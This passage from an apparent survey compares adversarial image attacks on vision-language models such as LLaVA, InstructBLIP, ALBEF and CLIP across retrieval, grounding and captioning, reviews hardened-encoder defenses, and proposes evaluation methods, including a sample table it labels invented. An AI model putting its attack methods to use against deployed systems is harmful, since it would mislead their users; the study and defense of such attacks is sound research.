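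The contrast is clearest for ViLT on visual reasoning, the task of deciding whether a sentence is true of a pair of images. The image-encoder loss alone had a very low success rate, and adding the Transformer loss made the attack effective. But ViLT's image encoder is only a linear projection of raw patches, and the rest of the processing happens in the Transformer. The result therefore reflects ViLT's architecture and can't show that visual reasoning depends less on visual features than captioning does.

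The loss also gives more weight to layers that produce more vectors, which has little to do with their importance. UniTAB's image encoder is a convolutional network whose early blocks produce many more vectors than its late ones. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the four stages of a standard convolutional network produce 3,136, 784, 196 and 49 vectors. If each stage counts as one block, three quarters of the image encoder's terms in the loss come from the first stage.

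*HQA-VLAttack* criticizes VLATTACK for treating layers as equally important. Its developers skipped one layer of a vision transformer at a time and measured how much the final output changed. Skipping a later layer changed it more. They didn't simply concentrate the attack on the last layers, because that could make it overfit to the surrogate. Each layer instead gets the weight

wₗ = cos( cₗ, c_top )

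where cₗ is the class token at layer l and c_top is the class token at the last layer. These weights rise more gently toward the top. Removing them made the attack less successful on retrieval, but the developers didn't repeat that test on grounding or captioning. Since the weights depend on the class token, they may suit retrieval better than tasks that read the patches. An attack on one layer at a time, with the same budget for every task, would show whether grounding and captioning depend on different layers from retrieval.

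### A CIDEr score of 2 or 126

Shen and colleagues ran VLATTACK again as a baseline for their own attack, with a very different result for captioning.

| | Yin and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model used to make the perturbation | pre-trained OFA | ALBEF for retrieval |
| Captioning model | fine-tuned OFA | BLIP |
| Budget | 16/255 | 2/255 |
| CIDEr before and after | 145.43, 2.16 | 133.02, 126.31 |

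Both columns report CIDEr for captioning on MSCOCO, so neither captioning's greater need for local detail nor the scoring can explain the difference. The objectives are at least similar, since VLATTACK disturbs features and never optimizes a caption. The remaining explanations are the change of model and the eightfold difference in budget, which this comparison can't separate. A larger budget would probably close only part of the gap, because even the strongest retrieval attacks at 8/255 left BLIP with a CIDEr of 56 or more. Running BSA on OFA at 2/255 would show how much of the collapse depended on the budget.

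Shen and colleagues' grounding result differs just as much from the earlier ones. VLATTACK made 96.14% of the retrieval model's correct image-to-text answers wrong, but it lowered the accuracy of the grounding version of ALBEF only from 58.46% to 56.67%, a loss of 3% of its correct answers. UniTAB lost about 90% of its correct answers under an attack with twice the budget. An attack therefore doesn't always transfer between models that share a pre-trained model. The ALBEF perturbation also had to transfer across two rounds of fine-tuning, because both the surrogate and the target had moved away from the original weights. In addition, the attack can't resize ALBEF's boxes, because they are ready-made.

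Shen and colleagues' tests allow attacks to be compared with the same surrogate, target and budget. SGA, which works through overall image-text similarity, harmed captions more than VLATTACK, which disturbs features throughout the network. If local features were the main obstacle, VLATTACK should have done more harm. SGA left BLIP with a CIDEr of 115.45, nearly 11 points lower than VLATTACK did, although their success rates on TCL were close, at 46.01% and 41.62%. SGA also did more harm by BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and SPICE. VLATTACK did slightly more by METEOR, but this may be an error in the table, since VLATTACK's CIDEr result is weaker than even Co-Attack's. VEAttack's estimate may still hold for an attacker who knows the encoder. Once the encoder changes, finding weaknesses common to both models seems to matter more than perturbing every patch.

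### From random questions to captions

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) test the objective more cleanly in *QAVA*. They wanted an altered photograph to produce wrong answers to questions the attacker had never seen. Their main target was InstructBLIP, an older multimodal model. Its Q-Former module, guided by the user's question, condenses the image features into 32 vectors, and the language model gets its information about the photograph from these vectors.

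The attack works as follows:

1. Pick ten random questions from a large dataset, whether or not they have anything to do with the photograph.
2. Compute the Q-Former's output q for the clean photograph and q′ for the altered one, with each question.
3. Use PGD to maximize the mean squared difference between q and q′, averaged over the questions, within a budget of 8/255.

For the park photograph, a question might be about the color of a bus. Zhang, Xie and colleagues compared this loss with the usual one, which makes the model's original answers to the random questions less likely. They then gave the altered photographs to the same model and asked for a short caption, without optimizing anything further.

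| What the loss measures | Questions the attacker used | Question-answering score | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 78.00 | 160.5 |
| Final answer | 10 random ones | 57.61 | 71.4 |
| Q-Former output | 10 random ones | 44.85 | 16.9 |
| Final answer | the 50 test questions | 42.41 | – |
| Q-Former output | the 50 test questions | 44.41 | – |

The Q-Former loss and the answer loss do about equally well when the attacker knows the questions. With random questions, the Q-Former loss does much better, especially for captioning. The model, budget and captioning score are the same for both losses, so this is strong evidence that the objective matters. The answer loss works well on the questions it was built for and fails mainly when the questions change, so bad weighting doesn't explain the gap here, though it could explain why attacking the output did worse than attacking the features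 on MiniGPT-v2.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for why irrelevant questions work. Questions about a bus and a hat may draw on many of the same visual features before the Q-Former condenses them, so disturbing those features for one question also disturbs them for the other. Disturbing all the Q-Former's layers instead of only the last made the attack slightly stronger, lowering the question-answering score from 44.07 to 42.54 when the attacker used 25 questions.

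Captioning, which the attacker never targeted, lost 89% of its score, and question answering, the original target, lost 43%. An attack can evidently harm another task more than the one it was designed for, but scoring exaggerates the difference. The score for yes-or-no questions fell only 22%, from 94.29 to 73.83, while the score for questions with neither a yes-or-no answer nor a number fell 67%, from 66.98 to 22.11. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, and the part of their score above chance fell 46%.

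On a version of InstructBLIP with a different language model, a variant of the attack without a fixed pixel limit cut the yes-or-no score to 18.41. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would score much higher, so the model had probably stopped giving either answer in many cases.

The same paper also tests the effect of the target model, using captions from two other systems. The perturbations came from InstructBLIP with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model.

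| Captioning model | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, attacked | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 160.5 | 16.9 | 89% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 89.7 | 12.9 | 86% |
| LLaVA | 116.9 | 82.3 | 30% |

MiniGPT-4 has the same type of image encoder as InstructBLIP and also uses a Q-Former, and its captions degraded almost as much. LLaVA, which has a different encoder, lost only 30%. The language model made much less difference. On question answering, these perturbations lowered the score of a 13-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP from 67.87 to 43.61, and perturbations made on that version lowered it to 42.90.

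### From class labels to captions

In a newer experiment that starts from classification, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026, *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*) put a familiar logo on photographs and optimized its colors, size and position until CLIP assigned the photograph to a class chosen by the attacker. The logo keeps its outline and is plainly visible, so no pixel budget applies. The method, LoSA, needs only CLIP's class scores and searches by trial and error. It optimizes a visible-light and an infrared photograph together, but the results here are for visible light.

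The team then reused the photographs to test captioning on six models. Four contain the type of CLIP encoder that LoSA had attacked, and two contain a different encoder, EVA-CLIP. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the captions from 0 to 100. A random patch is a useful control because it also hides part of the scene but isn't optimized.

| Captioning model | Image encoder | Clean | Random patch | LoSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
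| LLaVA-1.5 | attacked CLIP | 76.89 | 74.75 | 62.70 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | attacked CLIP | 84.73 | 77.45 | 73.44 |
| OpenFlamingo | attacked CLIP | 73.71 | 65.84 | 58.64 |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L | attacked CLIP | 82.56 | 78.00 | 77.58 |
| BLIP-2 Flan-T5-XL | EVA-CLIP | 84.72 | 77.93 | 76.81 |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | 80.31 | 68.65 | 65.73 |

InstructBLIP seems to be among the worst affected, losing nearly 15 points, but the random patch alone lowers its score by almost 12. LoSA lowers the score by a further 1 to 3 points beyond the random patch on the two EVA-CLIP models, and by a further 4 to 12 on three of the four models with the attacked encoder. The fourth, BLIP-2 ViT-L, loses less than half a point beyond the random patch. Sharing an encoder makes damage more likely, but the modules after the encoder can apparently remove most of it.

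On average, 29.86% of the captions described the attacker's chosen class as an object in the scene, close to the 22% to 35% success rates of the much older classifier attacks on Show-and-Tell. CLIP's class scores depend on its summary vector, so the local-features explanation correctly predicts that the attack would leave many captions intact. The explanation fits LLaVA-1.5 less well, because that model uses the patch vectors and still loses 12 points more than it does with a random patch.

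Zhang, Han and colleagues also asked the six models general questions about the photographs. Compared with a random patch, LoSA lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, much less than it lowered the model's caption score. With BLIP-2 Flan-T5-XL, accuracy fell by more than 4 percentage points and the caption score by only about 1 point. The two scales aren't equivalent and some of these differences are small, but which task the attack affects more again seems to depend on the model.

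## Whether hardened image encoders protect all three tasks

Many vision-language models rely on CLIP's image encoder, so an attack on that encoder can harm several tasks at once. For the same reason, retraining the encoder once to resist perturbations might make every model that contains it harder to attack. Researchers have tested such hardened encoders on captioning and retrieval, but none of the evaluations described here covers visual grounding.

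### Training an encoder on attacked images

The usual method is adversarial fine-tuning. Training starts from CLIP's weights θ. At each step, PGD attacks the current encoder, and the training algorithm then adjusts θ so that the attack does less harm:

min_θ E[ max L(x′) ], with x′ within ε of x

The text encoder normally stays frozen. Developers can then replace the old image encoder in a multimodal model such as LLaVA with the new one, without retraining the language model. The methods differ mainly in the loss L.

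TeCoA, the first such method for CLIP, uses class labels. Let c₁ to c_K be texts such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class, and let y be the photograph's true class. With s as the cosine similarity and τ as a constant, the loss is

L(x′) = −log[ exp(s(x′, c_y)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(x′, cₖ)/τ) ]

FARE, introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no text at all. It keeps the vector f(x′) of the attacked photograph close to the vector f₀(x) that the original encoder gives for the clean one:

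L(x′) = ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

If the park photograph is labeled "dog", TeCoA only trains the encoder to keep the image closer to "dog" than to the other classes, so the encoder can lose information about the red hat and the ball without increasing its training loss. FARE trains the encoder to preserve the whole original CLIP vector, including whatever it contains about the hat. LLaVA's language model was also trained on the original CLIP features, so an encoder that stays close to them should be easier to swap in.

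Measurements support both points. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) compared a small CLIP's vectors for clean photographs before and after fine-tuning. The average squared distance was 0.161 for FARE and 0.444 for TeCoA, which corresponds to average cosines of 0.92 and 0.78. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) examined the attacks that each method trains on. TeCoA's attack lowered a photograph's average similarity to its label from 0.285 to 0.120, but its similarity to a caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. FARE's attack lowered the label similarity to 0.170 and the caption similarity to 0.157. FARE therefore trains on images that have lost more of what a caption describes.

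### How much of a caption survives

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add captions to FARE's loss. Their method, DAFT, minimizes

L(x′) = max( s(x′, t⁻) − s(x′, t⁺) + 0.2, 0 ) + 0.5 · ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

Here t⁺ is the photograph's own caption and t⁻ is the most similar wrong caption in the batch. The first term is zero once t⁺ scores at least 0.2 higher than t⁻, so DAFT trains the encoder partly on retrieval.

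Each encoder was tested inside the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, on 1,000 MSCOCO photographs attacked with full access to the weights. The attack ran for 100 steps, then for another 100 at higher numerical precision on photographs whose captions still scored well. The table gives CIDEr scores. PMG-AFT is a variant of TeCoA that also uses the original model's predictions.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
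|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.6 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| TeCoA | 90.9 | 41.3 | 32.9 |
| PMG-AFT | 91.8 | 40.6 | 31.1 |
| FARE | 107.8 | 56.9 | 45.2 |
| DAFT | 105.3 | 59.9 | 48.1 |

DAFT scores about 3 points higher than FARE under attack and 2.5 points lower on clean photographs, so the choice between them is close. Under attack, both do far better than the undefended model, but at 4/255 they still lose more than half of their clean score. Wang and colleagues trained all four hardened encoders on MSCOCO, so Flickr30K is the fairer test. On Flickr30K, the undefended model fell from 83.2 to 2.1 at 4/255, and DAFT fell from 56.3 to 17.3.

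Class-label supervision seems to harm captioning. In a separate test at 2/255, FARE's loss alone left an average CIDEr of 39.2 over the two datasets, but adding class-label supervision lowered it to 26.3.

Cui and colleagues address a different weakness of FARE, which penalizes changes in the image vector equally in every direction. Their method, textual response-aware guidance (TRAG), penalizes a change Δr by Δrᵀ M Δr. The matrix M gives more weight to directions in which CLIP's text vectors move when the input to the text encoder changes slightly. Changes in those directions are the most likely to alter which texts match the photograph. If M were the identity matrix, the penalty would be the same as FARE's, apart from the scaling of the vectors.

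They trained the encoders on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and tested LLaVA on 500 MSCOCO photographs at 2/255. One attack used a single reference caption and 100 steps, while the other used up to five references with 20 steps each and kept the worst result for each photograph. Waseda and colleagues' method, QT-AFT, also trains with captions. AGFT trains the encoder to reproduce the original model's probabilities over a list of texts.

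| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | One reference | Up to five references |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 101.94 | 53.76 | 40.41 |
| AGFT | 102.91 | 54.69 | 38.43 |
| FARE | 115.67 | 92.47 | 70.05 |
| QT-AFT | 117.91 | 91.65 | 71.31 |
| TRAG | 116.15 | 93.77 | 73.47 |

This comparison doesn't include an undefended model, but the original LLaVA scores about 121 on clean photographs in the other two evaluations, so the best three encoders probably lower the clean score by around 5 points. Their scores under attack are also close together for a sample of 500.

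FARE's results show that scores from different papers are hardly comparable. Under attacks at 2/255, its CIDEr is 56.9 in one evaluation and 70.05 or 92.47 in the other, depending on the attack. The two evaluations differ in their training photographs, training budget and attacks.

### Hardening from the start

All these methods start with an already trained CLIP. Malik and colleagues also tested encoders that were attacked throughout large-scale training on images and texts from the web. These encoders don't produce CLIP's original features, so the team had to train LLaVA's connecting layer and language model to use them. The stronger attack in the last column is the one with several reference captions. Sim-CLIP also keeps features close to CLIP's. All scores are CIDEr on 500 MSCOCO photographs.

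| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| FARE | 108.69 | 67.22 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.80 | 60.68 | 38.06 | 14.96 |
| AdvXL-H | 106.33 | 92.06 | 70.91 | 43.90 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.31 | 102.26 | 80.96 | 53.14 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.66 | 109.73 | 87.79 | 57.23 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as LLaVA's usual encoder. It lowers the caption score on clean photographs by only one point and keeps three times as much of the score as FARE under the stronger attack. This is the best evidence so far that a defense can protect captions without making them noticeably worse. Unlike AdvXLCLIP-H, AdvXL-H had a further stage of training on ImageNet labels. It scores 16 points lower than AdvXLCLIP-H on clean photographs and 13 points lower under the stronger attack, which is another sign that training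 on class labels harms captioning.

Training the rest of LLaVA on attacked images helps only if the encoder is already robust. With the original CLIP, this training cut the clean score to 77.38, and the score under the stronger attack was only 1.26. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised the score under attack from 53.14 to 56.16 but lowered the clean score to 112.79. Malik and colleagues call the drop in clean performance minimal, citing an average decrease from 96.1 to 92.1 over MSCOCO and Flickr30K. However, the two clean scores in their table average 88.8, so the drop may be nearly twice as large.

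All these attackers had the hardened model's weights. Attackers who only have the original CLIP do much worse. When the team fine-tuned all of LLaVA, the version with FARE scored 117.94 on clean photographs and 114.07 on photographs altered at 8/255 to fool the version with CLIP. Photographs altered to fool the FARE version cut the CLIP version's score from 126.49 to 44.90.

Pairing a hardened encoder with the original CLIP loses most of the hardened encoder's protection, because an attacker can target the weaker encoder. A LLaVA that used both scored 125.94 on clean photographs but only 18.07 under attack at 4/255, compared with 93.21 for the hardened encoder alone.

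### Random noise before the encoder

A defense that takes less compute leaves the model unchanged and adds random noise to each image before the encoder processes it. Malik and colleagues tried this on the undefended LLaVA. The adversarial perturbation depends on a precise pattern, which the noise partly destroys. As they added more noise, the average cosine similarity between the features of an attacked photograph and those of its clean version rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The noise hardly worsened the captions of clean photographs.

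How much the attacker knew matters a great deal here. In the basic test, the attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the noise. The team then let the attacker prepare for it by maximizing the average loss over several noisy copies of the image:

(1/K) Σₖ L(x′ + nₖ)

The noise samples nₖ covered the range that the defender used, yet the defense still raised scores from near zero to about the level of the hardened models. But the team says it does not protect against an attacker who knows the whole procedure and adapts to it fully. Noise therefore hinders attackers with incomplete knowledge but can't replace a hardened encoder. Warning the model in the prompt that the image may be manipulated helped even less, with only marginal gains for the undefended model under the stronger attack.

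### Retrieval under attack

Cui and colleagues also tested retrieval, using a smaller CLIP that they had fine-tuned on captioned web images. They attacked only the photographs, running PGD for 20 steps at 2/255 to make them less similar to their own captions. The table gives R@1 on Flickr30K.

| Encoder | Image-to-text, clean | Attacked | Text-to-image, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 82.60% | 0.30% | 62.08% | 0.16% |
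| TeCoA | 69.20% | 45.00% | 55.96% | 34.44% |
| FARE | 78.70% | 52.50% | 61.62% | 39.34% |
| AGFT | 77.20% | 56.80% | 60.70% | 43.02% |
| TRAG | 81.10% | 58.70% | 65.78% | 46.72% |

Hardening clearly helps retrieval too, and TRAG improves clean text-to-image retrieval, perhaps because it trained on captions. But a retrieval attacker may also be able to change the text, and a hardened image encoder does little against that. With TRAG, the average of R@1 and R@10 for image-to-text retrieval is 89.2% without an attack, 73.7% when the attacker alters the photographs, and 54.2% when the attacker instead replaces one word in each caption. It falls to 35.4% when the attacker does both independently. Co-Attack, which coordinates the two changes, leaves it at 61.8%, so on this model Co-Attack is weaker than word replacement alone.

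AGFT's results show that robustness on one task can be a poor predictor of robustness on another. Under attack, AGFT beats FARE by about 4 points on image-to-text retrieval, but its captions have a CIDEr score of only 38.43, compared with 70.05 for FARE. The retrieval and captioning tests used different CLIP encoders. However, the same weights used for captioning were also tested on classification, where AGFT was slightly more robust, with an average accuracy under attack of 46.78% compared with FARE's 45.03%.

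The likely reason is that classification and retrieval use only the similarities between image and text vectors. AGFT preserves these similarities but lets the image vectors drift in other ways. On the smaller CLIP, the average squared distance between AGFT's vectors and the originals was 0.599, even larger than TeCoA's. LLaVA's language model takes the image features themselves as input, so the drift affects its output.

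### Why protected captions don't imply protected boxes

The DAFT evaluation covers classification, captioning and question answering. The TRAG evaluation adds retrieval, and Malik and colleagues add tests for invented objects and harmful output. None of them measures the accuracy of bounding boxes, and *Robust CLIP* explicitly leaves "perception related tasks" unexamined.

A good caption score under attack doesn't show that the model still locates objects correctly, because a caption rarely depends on exact positions. Suppose a perturbation makes the model mix up the positions of the two men in the park. "A man in a red hat throws a ball to a dog" is still a perfect caption, but the box for "the man in the red hat" now surrounds the man on the bench. The training losses of FARE, DAFT and TRAG don't rule this out. They constrain the single vector that CLIP compares with texts, but information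 about an object's position is largely in the patch vectors. Some protection must reach the patch vectors, since LLaVA takes them as input and its captions improve, but none of the losses requires the encoder to preserve information about position.

Heat-map grounding, as in ALBEF, has a further weakness because it relies on the gradient of the matching score. Two functions can have almost the same value at a point but very different gradients, so an encoder could keep the score stable while the heat moves from one man to the other. ALBEF also has its own image encoder, so developers can't simply swap in a hardened CLIP encoder.

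The attack budgets also differ for models that write coordinates. Gao and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-v2 at 16/255, twice the largest budget in the white-box captioning tests above. A hardened encoder that kept boxes accurate at 4/255 could still fail at 16/255.

In tests by Malik and colleagues on clean images, replacing CLIP with FARE lowered CIDEr on MSCOCO by 10%, but accuracy on questions about text in images fell by 28%, from 42.86% to 31.0%. On questions about whether an object is present, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 86.35 to 77.06. Hardening of this kind apparently removes fine detail that captions can do without, but grounding may need that detail to tell two similar objects apart. AdvXLCLIP-L lost only 9% on the text questions, so it seems the better candidate for grounding.

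Ran and Zhao's screenshot tests come closest to showing how well a defense protects grounding. Compression or blurring stopped most attacks, but the attackers hadn't prepared for either. A direct test of hardened encoders would put the original CLIP, FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L into the same box-writing model, train each version the same way, and attack the coordinates and captions of the same photographs with equal budgets.

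## How to compare robustness across retrieval, grounding and captioning

Attacks on one model's boxes and captions give results in different units, even with equal budgets. Shen and colleagues, for example, report the effect of their attack, RAO, as a share of the originally right answers for retrieval, a share of all answers for grounding, and an average similarity to human captions for captioning. These figures wouldn't show which task the attack affected most, even if all three came from a single model.

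### From accuracy to success rate

A drop in accuracy does at least set limits on the success rate. Let p be the accuracy before the attack, q the accuracy after it, and k the share of examples that the model gets right both times. The success rate is then (p − k)/p. The overlap k can't be larger than q. It also can't be smaller than p + q − 1, because two sets of right answers that add up to more than all the examples have to overlap. For any attack that lowers accuracy, this gives

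(p − q)/p ≤ success rate ≤ 1 − max(0, p + q − 1)/p

RAO lowered ALBEF's grounding accuracy from p = 0.5846 to q = 0.4242, so the attack's success rate was between 27% and 98%. Suppose ALBEF got 5,846 of 10,000 expressions right before the attack and 4,242 after it. At the lower limit, all 4,242 were also right before the attack, which made the other 1,604 right answers wrong. At the upper limit, the attack corrected all 4,154 of ALBEF's original errors, so only 88 of the originally right answers stayed right.

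The limits on the success rate are far apart because ALBEF made so many errors before the attack. If a retrieval model's R@1 fell from 95.9% to 25.9%, the success rate would have to be between 73% and 77%.

RAO's true rate is probably much nearer the lower limit, since nothing in the attack is designed to correct wrong boxes. It can still correct some by accident. If ALBEF first chose the man on the bench, a disturbed heat map might move the choice to the man in the red hat. For a rough estimate, suppose the attack makes ALBEF choose blindly for some of the expressions, and a blind choice is right with probability g. The success rate is then

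(1 − g)(p − q)/(p − g)

This gives 30% if g is 10%, and 33% if g is 20%. If g is 39.4%, which is the accuracy of the much stronger Qwen2.5-VL-72B on RefCOCO+ when given only the words "the one", RAO's success rate would be 51%.

An attack that systematically swaps objects could come much closer to the upper limit. If every photograph had just two candidate objects and the attack switched the choice in 95% of cases, accuracy would fall by the same 16 points. Ruling this out requires results for each expression.

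*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks on image classifiers and retests many of them under the same settings. It defines "success rate" differently, as the share of all attacked images that the model gets wrong, whether or not it got the clean image right. By this definition, RAO's success rate on grounding is 57.6%, but it would be 41.5% with no attack.

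This can make a hardened model look weak. In their tests, I-FGSM, a basic iterative attack, has a success rate of 39.7% against an adversarially trained classifier and only 7.5% against an ordinary vision transformer, most likely because the hardened classifier makes many errors on clean images. GRA, a much stronger attack, averages 67.9% over all 13 models and defenses, compared with 27.7% for I-FGSM, but reaches only 49.7% against the hardened classifier.

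### One model and one set of photographs

A fair comparison needs one model that does all three tasks with the same weights. Separately fine-tuned copies differ too much, since perturbations made with one version of ALBEF can lose most of their effect on another. OFA and many multimodal large language models can do all three tasks with one set of weights. For retrieval, such a model can rank captions by the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether a caption matches the image. The model has to run once for each image-caption pair, so a fixed gallery of 100 captions per photograph, including some incorrect ones that are similar to the correct ones, is more practical than all 5,000.

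The photographs can come from the part of MSCOCO that has both captions and referring expressions. Using one retrieval query, one expression and one caption request per photograph gives each task the same number of examples. Researchers should check whether the model trained on these photographs for one of the tasks, which could make that task look more robust. With 1,000 photographs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of three to four percentage points.

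Each photograph needs four altered versions, one with random noise and one attacked for each task. The model then does all three tasks on all four versions. The retrieval attack lowers the probability of "Yes" for the true caption, and the captioning attack lowers the probability of several correct captions. The grounding attack should maximize how far the box moves, because a loss that treats all digits alike makes coordinates look harder to attack than they are. In the noise version, each pixel value randomly goes up or down by the full perturbation budget.

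Results for text attacks belong in a separate table, because replacing a word can account for much of an attack's success on retrieval, while a captioning model takes no caption or expression as input. Evaluators should also check that changing the text hasn't changed the correct answer.

The comparison should be repeated at several perturbation budgets, such as 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, because damage may grow at different rates in different tasks. The resulting curve for each task also shows the budget at which half of the originally correct answers fail, which summarizes robustness in the same unit for every task.

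Attacks with the same perturbation budget can still use different amounts of computation. Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report how much computation they use, because many recent attacks gain strength by computing gradients on many copies of an image. RAO can compute up to eleven gradients per step, whereas ordinary PGD computes one. The same review recommends saving altered images as PNG or JPG files before testing them. Saving rounds a pixel value of 200.5 to 200 or 201, a change equal to a quarter of a 2/255 budget. PNG adds only this rounding, but JPG compression also smooths the adversarial pattern, so it acts as a weak defense and its results should be reported separately.

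### Baselines and a sample table

Random noise of the same size as the attack shows how much of the damage comes from the size of the change alone. A trivial answer shows what the model would score without using an input the task requires. This could be a random caption for retrieval; the box the model gives for "the one" for grounding; or the same sentence for every photograph for captioning.

The second baseline can considerably change how strong an attack appears. RAO removed 16 of ALBEF's 58 points on grounding, or 27%. If ALBEF could get 30% of expressions right without the phrase, losing all use of the phrase would lower its score by only 28 points, and RAO's 16 points would be 56% of that.

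Evaluating captioning also requires a rule for deciding whether a caption is correct, and the automatic rules are unreliable. The safest option is to show people the original photograph and ask them whether the caption names the main object and contains no false statement.

The following numbers are invented to show the format. They describe 1,000 photographs with only the image changed, at a budget of 4/255.

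| Task | Change to the image | Right before | Still right | Newly right | Success rate | Half fail at | Trivial answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | random noise | 900 | 891 | 5 | 1% | above 16 | 10 |
| Retrieval | attack on retrieval | 900 | 90 | 2 | 90% | 1 | 10 |
| Retrieval | attack on captioning | 900 | 405 | 10 | 55% | 3.5 | 10 |
| Grounding | random noise | 800 | 784 | 10 | 2% | above 16 | 300 |
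| Grounding | attack on retrieval | 800 | 560 | 40 | 30% | 9 | 300 |
| Grounding | attack on grounding | 800 | 120 | 10 | 85% | 1.5 | 300 |
| Captioning | random noise | 850 | 833 | 8 | 2% | above 16 | 20 |
| Captioning | attack on retrieval | 850 | 510 | 20 | 40% | 6 | 20 |
| Captioning | attack on captioning | 850 | 85 | 3 | 90% | 1 | 20 |

- "Right before" is the number of correct answers for the clean photographs.
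- "Still right" is the number of those answers that survive the change.
- "Newly right" is the number of original errors that the change happens to correct.
- "Success rate" is the share of originally right answers that become wrong.
- "Half fail at" is the budget, in brightness levels, at which the success rate reaches 50%.
- "Trivial answer" is the number of correct answers that the trivial baseline gives.

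Under the attack on retrieval, the model fails on 90% of retrieval queries but only 30% of expressions, so grounding looks far more robust. The attack on grounding removes nearly all of that advantage. It leaves the model with only 130 correct answers, fewer than the 300 it gets without the phrase, so the attack must be steering boxes toward wrong objects. If a paper reported only accuracy, readers would see grounding fall from 80% to 60% under the retrieval attack, but the attack's success rate could be anywhere from 25% to 50%.

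### Ordinary blur and noise

Photographs also get worse without an attacker, through camera shake, fog or compression. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) applied 17 such corruptions, each at five strengths, and tested retrieval, captioning and other tasks. For every task, it reported the fraction of the clean score that was lost, (clean score − corrupted score) / clean score.

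BLIP does both tasks, with a separately fine-tuned version for each. The benchmark measures retrieval with RSUM, the sum of R@1, R@5 and R@10 in both directions, with a maximum of 600. The table gives BLIP's results on MSCOCO. The averages are recalculated from the results for the 17 corruptions, and the clean RSUM is inferred from the paper's results for altered text.

| Task and score | Clean | Average over 17 corruptions | Relative loss |
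|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, RSUM | 516 | 457 | 11% |
| Captioning, ROUGE-L | 60.0 | 52.8 | 12% |
| Captioning, METEOR | 31.0 | 25.8 | 17% |
| Captioning, BLEU-4 | 39.7 | 30.9 | 22% |
| Captioning, CIDEr | 133.3 | 98.6 | 26% |

The paper itself reports a CIDEr loss of 30.1%, but it seems to have calculated its averages for BLIP's captions by dividing the sum of 17 results by 18.

Corruptions harm captioning more than twice as much as retrieval when captioning is measured by CIDEr, but about equally when it is measured by ROUGE-L. RSUM can also understate the harm to retrieval, because a caption that drops from first to third place still counts toward R@5 and R@10. BLIP's image-to-text R@1 averages 66.9% over the corruptions and is 79.1% under the mildest one, so its relative loss is at least about 15%. The benchmark therefore suggests that captioning suffers at least as much as retrieval,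 but it doesn't establish the size of the difference. Qiu and colleagues left grounding to future work.

This order is reversed when retrieval attacks are tested on captioning, with retrieval suffering most. The difference makes sense because retrieval attacks are designed to disrupt retrieval, while blur isn't aimed at any particular task. This is further evidence that captioning seems robust largely because the attacks tested on it were aimed at other tasks.

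The ranking of image corruptions by harm is very similar for retrieval and captioning. Zoom blur, pixelation and an artistic restyling do the most harm to both, and glass blur and brightness changes do the least. Across all 17 corruptions, the rank correlation between BLIP's retrieval score (RSUM) and its captioning score (CIDEr) is 0.93. The ranking of attacks is less consistent across tasks. On OFA, SSP did more harm than FDA to captions but less to grounding. A ranking of corruptions from one task may therefore carry over to another even where a ranking of attacks doesn't.

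A model's robustness to corruptions is a poor guide to its robustness to attacks. The benchmark's Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation ranges from 20 to 97 brightness levels depending on its strength, lowered BLIP's CIDEr by 25% on average. RAO lowered it by 21% without changing any pixel value by more than two levels. For retrieval, Qiu and colleagues also tested a one-step gradient attack, which cut ALBEF's RSUM on MSCOCO by 57%. The corruptions cut it by 13% on average, and even zoom blur cut it by only 44%.

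A relative score can also hide which model is better to use. CLIP without fine-tuning lost 11% of its RSUM on MSCOCO and fine-tuned ALBEF lost 13%, so CLIP counts as more robust. But ALBEF scored 438 on corrupted photographs, more than CLIP's 395 on clean ones. Papers should report the scores on clean and corrupted images along with the relative loss.

The benchmark's human check would be worth copying in attack studies. Ten people each judged 5,000 altered image-text pairs from MSCOCO and found that 99% still matched. The same check would show how often replacing a word in a text attack changes the right answer.

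### Retrieval as the default test

Retrieval is the obvious place to start because a program can score it without human judges. The captioning rows of the sample table would require people to judge 4,000 captions, including the clean ones, for a single budget. Retrieval is also sensitive, since a small change in similarity can put a wrong caption first. Yu and colleagues argue on more principled grounds that retrieval is a natural common test, because both directions depend directly on the representation that images and texts share. They treat grounding and captioning as complementary evidence.

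Some evidence supports using retrieval to compare attacks on grounding and captioning. Across the nine attacks that Shen and colleagues built on ALBEF, image-to-text success on TCL has a rank correlation of 0.87 with damage to ALBEF's grounding accuracy and 0.75 with damage to BLIP's CIDEr. The grounding figures probably mix budgets, so the first correlation is less certain. Retrieval clearly separates weak attacks from strong ones, but it is much less useful for comparing strong attacks with each other, as the results for SADCA and SimVLA showed.

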